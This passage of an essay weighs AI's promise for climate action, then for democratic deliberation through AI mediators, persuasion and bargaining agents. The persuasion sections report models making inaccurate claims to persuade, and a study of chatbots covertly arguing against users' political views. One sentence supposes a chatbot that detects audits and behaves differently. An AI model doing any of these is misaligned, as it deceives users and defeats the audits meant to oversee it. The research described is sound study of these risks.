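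Better ideas could also make carbon removal affordable. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century. Filtering it out of the air with machines now costs several hundred dollars per tonne. At $500 per tonne, the bill would be $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A tenfold fall in cost, to $50 per tonne, would reduce the bill to $16 trillion, which the world could afford if it spread the cost over several decades.

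### How much AI could save, and how much it uses

AI can also save energy without inventing anything new, for example by adjusting a building's heating or predicting how much power a wind farm will produce. Two well-known estimates try to add up such savings. One is by Nicholas Stern and colleagues at the London School of Economics, who published it in *npj Climate Action* in 2025. The other is by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, and dates from the same year. Both look ahead to 2035:

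| Billion tonnes a year in 2035 | Stern and colleagues | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions that AI could save | 3.2 to 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Emissions from data centres | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

In both estimates, AI prevents more emissions than it causes, but the savings are modest compared with the roughly 26 billion tonnes that a 45% cut requires.

Estimates of how much AI could cut emissions also depend on what people do. Stern and colleagues looked at electricity, cars, and meat and dairy. Up to 3 billion tonnes of their savings come from food. They assume that AI will make alternatives to meat and milk cheaper and tastier, and that many people will switch. In electricity, they assume that AI raises the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%. The IEA assumes that companies everywhere adopt existing AI tools. It warned that nothing was then driving adoption on that scale, so the real savings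 could be marginal. But its estimate leaves out anything that AI might invent.

AI's own energy use is easy to exaggerate. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, write that AI will account for 3% of global consumption by 2030, without saying of what. The IEA has a similar figure for electricity. It expects all data centres, including those that don't run AI, to use just under 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 1.5% in 2024. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so this is roughly 0.6% of all energy. The forecast is from April 2025, and companies have expanded their building plans since, so actual use may be higher.

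Even a small share can do lasting damage if it leads to new fossil-fuel plants, because a gas plant that opens next year could still be running in the 2060s. In an interview with Marx (2026), *The AI Buildout Is a Boon for the Fossil Fuel Industry*, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi describes a surge in fossil-fuel investment caused by data centres. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the writer Naomi Klein calls AI's energy demand a lifeline for the industry.

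The estimated savings may also be too high, because few studies of AI and the environment consider wider changes in how people and institutions behave. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies and found that 82% were positive about AI's effects, but only 11% considered these wider changes. Of the studies that did, 53% were positive, compared with 92% of those that looked at a single application, such as a smart grid. For example, a self-driving electric taxi uses less energy per kilometre than an ordinary car, but people may travel much further if they can sleep on the way. Oil companies also use AI to find and extract oil more cheaply.

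### Ten countries that would all gain from cutting emissions

Suppose ten countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 5, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each pays 5 and gets a benefit of 10, but a country that cuts alone pays 5 for a benefit of 1.

If the other nine countries cut their emissions, the tenth gains 5 by cutting too and 9 by doing nothing. Whatever the others do, each country is better off by 4 if it doesn't cut. All ten can work this out, so none of them cuts. A more intelligent adviser would also tell each government not to cut.

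Now suppose that somebody invents a cheaper way to cut:

| One country's gain or loss | Cost of 5 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all ten countries cut | +5 | +8 | +9.2 |
| If it cuts alone | −4 | −1 | +0.2 |

If cutting emissions costs each country 0.8 and brings that country a benefit of 1, self-interest is enough to make each one do it, without a treaty or concern for the others. The best argument for expecting AI to help with climate change is that an invention could lower the cost this far and so remove the conflict of interest.

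But a lower cost is not enough if it is still above 1. At a cost of 2, the countries would gain even more by acting together, but still none would act alone.

Countries can sometimes cooperate without anyone to enforce the agreement. At a cost of 5, six countries could agree to cut only if all six do, and each would gain 1. If one left, the other five would only break even and would have no reason to continue, so the country that left would lose its gain too. But the four countries outside the agreement would gain 6 each without cutting. The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that such treaties tend to attract few members just when cooperation would be most valuable. At a cost of 2, an agreement among three countries would hold together, but members of a larger one would be tempted to leave. In this simple model, cheaper technology can mean that fewer countries cut, until the cost falls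 below 1.

Penalties can also change the result. If the ten countries imposed a penalty of more than 4, for example through tariffs, on any country that didn't cut emissions, each of them would do better by cutting. The European Union's carbon charge on some imports, which took effect in 2026, works somewhat like this.

AI might make agreements easier to keep. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could help countries make credible commitments and check whether others keep theirs. Researchers already use AI and satellite images to estimate emissions from individual power plants. Such monitoring would help detect secret cheating, but it would not stop a country from leaving an agreement openly. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C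 of progress.

Carbon removal is especially hard to pay for because, unlike a solar panel, it produces nothing to sell. Gordon notes that in climate models it grows a thousandfold within a few decades, although it makes no one any money. In 2023 the US government estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers a tenth of this damage gains $19 when it removes a tonne. So if AI lowered the cost of removal from $500 to $50 a tonne, the benefit to the world would far exceed the cost, but that country would still lose $31 on each tonne it paid to remove alone.

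Some technology may be so cheap that one country could use it without the consent of others. Planes could spray particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, probably for a few billion dollars a year. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks AI could improve the science behind this. A single country could afford to cool the whole planet, but doing so might also change rainfall in a neighbouring country that never agreed to it. Governments would then have to decide who chooses the global temperature.

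### What cheap solar power has changed

Electricity from a new large solar park cost about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about 4 cents in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. That year, 91% of new renewable power projects produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant could. Battery prices have also fallen by more than 90% since 2010, to $108 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, according to the research company BloombergNEF.

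Many buyers now choose solar power for selfish reasons. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, mostly because households and businesses wanted to escape high electricity prices and power cuts. These buyers acted like the countries whose cost has fallen to 0.8.

AI had little to do with the fall in solar panel prices. Prices have dropped by roughly 20% each time total world production has doubled, as factories found many small ways to improve the panels. The early panels were expensive and needed buyers, which Germany encouraged by paying generously for solar power in the 2000s, and China built huge factories. AI might have found some of the improvements sooner, but manufacturers also learned from making the panels.

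O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, conclude that "we already have the technologies we need" and that the barriers are social, economic and political. This is largely true of electricity and cars, but less true of flying and making fertiliser, which nobody can yet do cleanly at a competitive price. AI-led research could do the most good there, because clean methods still cost far more than the price at which countries would adopt them on their own.

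Emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about 1% or less in 2025, despite cheap solar power. One reason is that a new solar park has to compete with old power plants as well as new ones. If solar electricity costs $43 per megawatt-hour and electricity from a new coal plant costs $70, nobody who needs a new plant would choose coal. But the owner of an existing coal plant will keep running it if its fuel and wages cost only $30 per megawatt-hour. The journalist James Temple makes this point about the whole economy in an essay reposted by Jointings. The world has invested trillions of dollars in power plants, steel mills, boilers and cars that burn fossil fuels, and few owners will write them off while they still work.

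Better technology could close the old plants too, if it brought the cost of solar power and storage below $30. But the owners have a vested interest, much like Karachi's tanker operators, and would probably ask their governments for protection first.

Electricity also has to get from the solar park to the customer. In 2023 the IEA counted at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable power projects waiting for a connection to the grid. A new solar or wind farm takes one to five years to plan and build, but a new power line often takes five to fifteen. The developers of SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years on plans and permits before starting construction in 2023.

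AI can shorten some of the delays in expanding the power grid. The IEA estimates that sensors and AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines by showing operators when the wires are cool enough to carry more power. AI could also draft the environmental studies for new lines and find routes that upset fewer people. Landowners along the route would still have the right to object, and many people would want to keep that right even if it slows down a good project.

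### What is future damage worth today?

People also disagree about how much to do for those who aren't born yet. Suppose that climate change will cause $1,000 billion of damage in 100 years, and a government wants to know how much it should pay today to prevent this. Economists use a discount rate, which works like interest in reverse:

value today = damage / (1 + *r*)<sup>100</sup>

At a discount rate *r* of 1.4%, the damage counts as about $249 billion today, compared with about $12 billion at 4.5%. The government would spend about twenty times as much at the lower rate, although the forecast of the damage is the same.

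The rate usually comes from a formula with three parts:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is how fast people's incomes will grow, *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is how much less we count people's welfare only because they live later.

Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government used a *δ* of 0.1%, an *η* of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. A *δ* of 1.5%, an *η* of 1.5 and growth of 2% give 4.5%, which is closer to the rates the economist William Nordhaus has used.

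Only *g* is a forecast. Choosing *δ* is an ethical decision, because at 1.5% the welfare of someone living 100 years from now counts for only 23% as much as ours. Stern thought that a person's date of birth was no reason to care less about them, and allowed 0.1% only because humanity might not survive. *η* is also partly ethical, because it sets how much more a dollar should count when it goes to a poorer person, a kind of judgment governments also make when they set taxes.

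Nordhaus preferred to infer these values from how people save and invest. If other investments earn 4.5% a year, $12 billion invested today would grow to about $1,000 billion in 100 years, enough to compensate everyone for the damage. This is a good argument if somebody will set the money aside and pay the victims, but nobody has a plan to do that.

If AI makes incomes grow by 5% a year, even Stern's values give a discount rate of 5.1%, and the damage counts as only $7 billion. People who expect an AI boom therefore have a reason to spend less on the climate now, because they expect their descendants to be much richer. Gordon thinks Huang's promises resemble Nordhaus's early models.

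But a possible boom is a much weaker reason than a certain one. Suppose we use Stern's values and give the boom a 50% chance, with growth of 1.3% otherwise. The damage then counts as $7 billion with the boom and $249 billion without it. The average is $128 billion, still about half of Stern's figure. The argument also assumes that money can make up for what people lose and that the boom reaches those who suffer the damage, who may be farmers in countries that haven't benefited from AI. A superintelligence might forecast growth much better than economists do, but it couldn't discover the correct value of *δ* from more data.

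### Could the economy grow too much?

O'Neill and colleagues think that if AGI led to explosive economic growth, the result could be catastrophic for the environment. They belong to the post-growth movement, whose members think rich countries should aim for well-being within environmental limits rather than a larger GDP. In their view, economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, and extra income does little for people whose needs are already met.

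O'Neill and colleagues expect efficiency to help less than engineers hope because of the rebound effect. Suppose AI halves the energy that a factory needs for each chair. Chairs become cheaper, so people buy more of them. If sales rise by 30%, the factory still uses 35% less energy than before, but if sales double, it saves nothing. They therefore want high taxes on environmental damage or caps on total resource use, which would hold however many chairs people bought.

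Defenders of growth reply that countries can get richer while they pollute less. Britain's economy has grown by about 80% since 1990, and its emissions have roughly halved. Part of the fall came from factories moving abroad, but Britain's emissions have also fallen in recent decades if we count the goods it imports. In a 2023 study, Jason Hickel and O'Neill's co-author Jefim Vogel found that 11 of 36 rich countries had grown between 2013 and 2019 while their emissions fell, including those from imports. But at that pace, these 11 countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%. Clean technology has become much cheaper since then, so they could probably cut emissions faster now.

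The evidence is worse for materials. The world economy has grown about fivefold since 1970, and people now extract more than three times as much sand, metal, wood, fuel and other material each year. Each dollar of output takes less material than before, but the total keeps rising.

UNEP's numbers help to show how much growth matters for the climate. To cut emissions by 45% by 2035, the world would have to reduce them by 5.7% a year. If the economy grows in the meantime, emissions per dollar of output have to fall faster than that:

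| Yearly growth of the world economy | Yearly fall needed in emissions per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| 3%, about the recent rate | 8.4% |
| 10%, an AI boom | 14.3% |

In recent years, emissions per dollar of economic output have fallen by only about 2% a year. Even without growth, the world would have to cut them nearly three times as fast, so ending growth can't replace better technology. But an AI boom would make the task much harder unless AI also sped up the switch to clean energy.

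In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) imagines an economy with superintelligence and almost perfect technology, and points out that even a clean source like fusion would heat the planet, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat is tiny today, and would have to grow about 75-fold to warm the Earth as much as people's greenhouse gases and other pollution do now. That would take more than two centuries if energy use grew by 2% a year, but about 45 years at 10%. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Pueyo also grants that GDP could keep growing through things like online services, which need not use more energy.

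The post-growth remedy would be politically hard to adopt. O'Neill and colleagues say the world has failed on climate change because people don't act on what they know, but a worldwide cap on resources would need the same governments to act. Voters who resist a small fuel tax are unlikely to accept a limit on the whole economy. A country that adopted a strict cap alone would also pay most of the cost for a small share of the benefit, like the first of the ten countries to cut.

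### Should the world wait for AGI?

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said at a conference in October 2024 that the world wouldn't meet its climate goals anyway, because it wasn't organised to do so. He said he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back.

Letting data centres use more electricity in the hope that AI will help cut emissions is a fairly small risk. The IEA estimates that they will emit up to 0.5 billion tonnes a year in 2035, less than 1% of what the world emits today. AI might save more than that, and companies could reduce the risk by paying for clean power.

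Delaying cuts everywhere else until AGI arrives would risk much more. Every five years of emissions at the present level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. A ten-year wait would therefore add about 0.2°C, and another 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air. Each further fraction of a degree does more harm, so missing the 1.5°C goal is a poor reason to stop trying, even though Schmidt was right that the world would miss it.

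Suppose a country can avoid a tonne of emissions for $50 today. If it waits ten years, removing that tonne from the air will cost $10 if AGI has arrived and $300 if it hasn't. With an 80% chance of AGI, the expected cost of waiting is $68 (80% of $10 plus 20% of $300), so it's better to act now. Waiting makes sense only if the chance is above about 86%. Discounting the later payment would lower this threshold, and counting the damage from ten more years of warming would raise it.

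MacAskill and Moorhouse take the arrival of superintelligence very seriously, but they warn against leaving every problem to it. They accept that some work can wait, such as a large search for drugs by hand if AI will soon be much better at finding them. Waiting is a mistake when an opportunity will close, or when the work takes years however good the advice is, as with new treaties and institutions. They were writing mainly about the problems AI itself will bring, but the distinction fits climate change well. Researchers could perhaps leave some battery chemistry to later AI systems, but governments can't put off cutting emissions in the same way, because carbon dioxide stays in the air.

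Hattiangadi and colleagues think AGI is unlikely to arrive in time to help. They argue that nobody can give a precise roadmap to it, and that the expectation of AGI soon is "baseless". That word is too strong, because inventors have often succeeded without a precise roadmap, and AI systems went from slightly improving known results in 2025 to helping solve problems in 2026 that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The lack of a roadmap makes the date uncertain, but it doesn't justify confidence that AGI is far away.

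But their worry about timing applies even if AGI arrives soon. UNEP's path requires an 18% cut in emissions by 2030. If AGI came in 2028 with designs for a perfect battery, companies would have two years to build the factories, replace the cars and connect the power lines. Robots might do this much faster, but they would have to be built first. A Project Syndicate essay in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives in 2035, after $15 trillion of investment, but says the world will be passing 1.5°C of warming by then.

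Governments can also delay action, without admitting it, by asking for more research. Rehak (2024), in *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, uses the word "unformation" for findings that nobody needs in order to act, such as more detailed data about a forest that everyone knows is dying. Rehak fears that decision-makers will use AI to collect more unformation and put off acting. The warning is fair for forests, but better information can be very useful elsewhere, for example when a grid operator needs to know how much wind there will be tomorrow.

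Much of the slow work would be useful whether or not AGI comes soon. A government that starts planning a power line in 2027 might finish it by 2037, and the line could carry electricity from today's solar panels or from whatever AI has invented by then.

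## Political disagreement: machines that help people agree

A new power line needs people's consent as well as engineering, and new taxes and school timetables need consent too. Skilled mediators help people to agree, and much of their work is intellectual, because they have to understand what each side wants and find terms that everyone can accept. Critics of the optimistic view often treat the need for consent as the point where intelligence stops being useful, but if AI could do mediators' work cheaply for thousands of people at once, more intelligence could help with politics too.

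### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind ran the best-known test of this idea. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people would reach agreement if they reasoned together under ideal conditions.

The machine works with groups of about five people, who never talk to one another directly. They spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

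1. Each person writes a short private opinion and gives reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements that might express what the group has in common.
3. A second language model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the statements that did best.
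5. The real people rank these statements, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates and holds another simulated election. People rank the revised statements and say whether they prefer the new winner to the old one.

The voting rule in the simulated election matters because the model may write several versions of the same idea. Suppose three of five people like a compromise and two prefer a rival statement. If the compromise appears in three versions, each might get one first choice, and the rival would win with two. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time, so near-copies don't split the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people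 endorsed.

### Less division, and a fair hearing for minorities

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues gave one member some training as a mediator and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people agreed with them more even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, though no fairer as summaries. The human mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have beaten the machine. The machine's greater advantage is probably speed, since it writes a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

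The groups also became less divided. The researchers scored agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person switching to the majority in a divided group of five raises that group's score by 40 points, so the average rise is what we would see if one person switched in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

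Members of other groups read one another's opinions without a mediator, and their scores did not change, which suggests that learning what the others thought was not enough. But views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure, rather than AI, may explain the convergence.

A machine built to win broad approval might favour the majority. To check this, the researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a scale between the two sides. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, slightly more than the minority's share. However, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

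The last experiment was a small online citizens' assembly. In spring 2023, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine contested questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Participants in a full citizens' assembly would hear expert witnesses, but these participants did not, and no law depended on what they decided.

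### What has happened since

The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Newer models can read more than a thousand opinions at once, but in their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues worry more about checking the results. A person can compare a statement with five opinions but not with 1,000, so people might not notice if the machine made up a view that no one held. It might also write a statement so bland that everyone could agree with it.

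They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statements at every stage. This seems sensible, but a view held by one person at each table could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people share it.

Governments have begun to use simpler tools. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how Engaged California, a state programme, used AI to sort residents' views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. Stanford researchers have tested an online discussion platform with the government of Washington, DC, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital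 Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a study of 50 uses in 22 countries, where AI most often sorts comments, translates or answers questions.

These tools help officials learn what people want, but officials still decide what to do about it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks public consultations by how much power they transfer, from advice that leaders can ignore to decisions they can't veto. In one of its examples, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans what principles an AI system should follow. The company trained a research model on the results and later used one of the resulting principles to train a model it released. The public had some influence over these models, but only as much as the company chose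 to give.

Weinberg thinks that the tools for large public discussions already exist and that the remaining obstacles are political and bureaucratic. For example, many public bodies have nobody who can judge whether an AI system summarises comments fairly, so they depend on the company that sells it. Some people also don't want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI.

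### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Even a perfect mediator can't always say what a group wants, because sometimes no answer exists. Suppose three councillors disagree about the town library. They can repair it (A), extend it (B) or replace it with a new building (C):

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | A | B | C |
| Councillor 2 | B | C | A |
| Councillor 3 | C | A | B |

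Councillor 3 wants a new building and thinks an extension would use up the money for one, so repairs are her or his second choice. Each of these rankings is reasonable. But councillors 1 and 3 prefer A to B, councillors 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and councillors 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whatever the council chooses, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If the council first votes between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The option that enters last always wins, so a machine that set the order of the votes could determine the result.

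In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a ranking for the whole group, and set these conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings that the voters might have.
- The group's ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how each voter compares A with B. It doesn't matter where they put C.
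- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

No rule can meet all these conditions when there are two or more voters and three or more options. This is a matter of logic, so even a superintelligence could not find an exception.

But people can still make good decisions, because a rule can be useful without meeting every condition. Many voting rules break the condition about C. Suppose each of five voters gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the options A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two voters then decide that C is worse than A, their ranking becomes B-A-C, and A beats B by 8 points to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

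The Schulze method breaks the same condition. When three options form a cycle, it drops the narrowest majority and uses the other two to find the winner. That works well in most cases, but the councillors' majorities are all equally narrow, so the result would be a tie.

Arrow's theorem also treats voters' rankings as fixed, but discussion can change them. Suppose the other councillors convince councillor 3 that the town could never afford a new building, so an extension would not use up money for one. Councillor 3 still likes the new building best but now prefers an extension to repairs, so the ranking becomes C-B-A. The extension then beats each alternative by two votes to one.

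The cycle has disappeared because all three councillors now see the options as a scale from small to large and like each option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles among an odd number of such voters. In 2013 the political philosopher Christian List and colleagues found that organised discussions tended to bring people's rankings closer to this pattern, although they still disagreed about which option was best.

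Intelligence can also add new options. An architect might design an extension that could later become the first wing of a new building, and all three councillors might like it better than their previous favourites. The Habermas Machine does something similar when it writes statements that nobody in the group had thought of.

A group could also escape Arrow's conditions by measuring how strongly people feel about the options, not just how they rank them. This would require comparing one person's disappointment with another's. Tessler and colleagues point out that this method could also reward people who overstate their feelings.

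Asking people to rank options doesn't guarantee honest answers, either. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if three or more options can win, any voting rule that doesn't use chance or let one person dictate the result will sometimes reward a voter for lying about their preferences. A more capable mediator could make a useful lie harder to find, but voters may also have capable advisers to help them find one.

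### Can agreement hide a conflict?

Suppose tenants and landlords all endorse a statement that homes should be affordable and well maintained, but still disagree about who should pay for repairs. If the town council reads the statement and thinks the dispute is over, the tenants may be worse off than if everyone had openly disagreed.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) discusses several critics who make this kind of objection. One of them, Palomo Hernández, argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a study of the Habermas Machine, that its designers took a view of what discussion is for when they chose what to optimise. The machine looks for statements that people will endorse, but someone who thinks discussion should expose injustice might want a statement that makes half the group uncomfortable. Weinberg adds that AI summaries tend to make people sound more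 united than they are. For example, a summary might turn a split over whether to fund rural clinics or city hospitals into broad support for better healthcare.

The experiments are also a weak test of real politics. Most participants came from an online research platform and discussed three questions in about an hour. Nobody's rent or job depended on the result. People with something to lose might exaggerate, refuse to compromise or get a lawyer to write their opinion. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

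*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a discussion. Neighbours who have argued face to face might learn to trust each other enough to keep a bargain, which is less likely if they have never met and have only approved the same paragraph.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground doesn't require full agreement. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, so people know what they still need to vote on or negotiate. Private critiques also let shy people object without confronting anyone. Zaghouani would go further and require every statement to list the conflicts that remain. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and nothing would count as the group's view until people had approved it.

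These are good answers to the worry about hidden conflict, since a designer can reward a machine for stating disagreements clearly, but they leave open how people would behave with money or power at stake. The best way to find out would be to try the machine on real but limited disputes. Tessler and colleagues suggest school boards and neighbourhood associations, where a mistake would do less harm than in a national parliament.

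### How well can AI change people's minds?

AI can mediate by looking for terms that people can accept. It can also persuade, by starting with a conclusion and trying to convince people of it.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. The leading models of the time moved people's views by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

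The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce a 26.5-point shift among people who disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims may be a side effect of these methods, since telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

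AI now persuades better than very skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than they did. When the debaters returned after training against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per message and made it reply as slowly as a person. So the AI seems to have won by supplying more information in the same time, rather than by finding arguments that no human could.

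AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that talking with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was largest among people who already supported the cause. Factual arguments, which worked best for changing opinions, were the least effective way to get signatures.

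In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots covertly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

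| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

Measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's views differ, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. Hidden persuasion did little partly because 40% of the people assigned to receive it never saw the argument. The others usually saw only a few sentences of it in a conversation about something else, and those who saw more weren't more persuaded. People also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

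This result is fairly reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but less so about a company that made its chatbot argue more forcefully, since Velez and colleagues deliberately kept theirs subtle. They also note that even a small effect could matter in a close election. The result offers little reassurance about AI mediators. People go to a mediator to discuss politics, so one with a hidden aim would have all the opportunities that this chatbot lacked. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had changed people's views in their experiments, but someone would have to repeat that check for every new system.

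### Informing people and manipulating them

We can't tell from the size of a change in opinion whether it came from manipulation. If a voter fears that a tax will cost her $2,000 and learns that it will cost $200, she may completely change her mind, and rightly so. It matters more whether the speaker's claims are true, whether the speaker leaves out strong opposing points, and whether the voter knows whose aims the speaker serves.

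One useful test is whether she would keep her new opinion after learning how the machine had changed it. With the correct tax bill, she probably would. But suppose the machine had made 22 claims in a few minutes, about what Hackenburg and colleagues expect from the most persuasive system, and six or seven were wrong. She would then have good reason to reconsider, even if she had enjoyed the conversation and felt well informed.

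The same ability can help voters if nobody chooses the conclusion for them. An AI system could present the best case for each side and answer questions at whatever length the voter wanted. Outsiders can also test whether a chatbot is neutral, because any persuasion has to appear in what it writes. Velez and colleagues suggest regular audits that ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have changed politically. The audits would work less well if the chatbot detected them and behaved differently.

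### AI agents that bargain for everyone

The winners from a reform can often afford to compensate the losers, such as the tanker owners who stand in the way of new water pipes. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights were clear and bargaining cost nothing, people would agree to any change that brought more gains than losses. In practice, bargaining among thousands of people costs far too much. In 2025 Seb Krier of Google DeepMind proposed that AI agents could make bargaining cheap enough for almost everyone to take part.

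Suppose a power line would bring electricity users a benefit of $10 million after construction costs, but would spoil the view for 400 households, a loss worth $10,000 to each, or $4 million in total. The net gain would be $6 million. If a deal with each household takes $20,000 of lawyers' and officials' time, the negotiations cost $8 million and nobody builds the line. If AI agents can negotiate for $100 per household, the total is only $40,000, and nearly all of the $6 million is left to share.

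This could unblock many worthwhile projects, but somebody has to settle people's initial rights before the agents can start. If the households have the right to refuse the line, the company must pay them at least $4 million. If the company has the right to build it, the households would have to offer about $10 million to stop it, far more than the line costs them, so the company builds it and pays them nothing. The line gets built either way, but the households are at least $4 million worse off under the second rule. The two sides can't settle who has the right by bargaining, because what each can demand depends on its rights. A court or parliament has to choose the rule, and people will fight over that choice as they do over taxes.

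The agents also need honest reports of what people would lose. If every household can block the line, each has a reason to exaggerate its losses. If all 400 ask for $30,000 instead of $10,000, the total is $12 million for a project worth $10 million, and the deal collapses. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone must consent and only they know their own losses, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the project is clearly worthwhile. Faster agents don't remove this problem, because agents loyal to their households will also hold out for more money.

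When some owners hold out, governments usually buy the land compulsorily and let a court set the compensation. AI could make this fairer by using the prices of houses near other power lines to estimate each household's loss, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. But some owners would still feel underpaid, and the state would be overruling them rather than reaching a deal.

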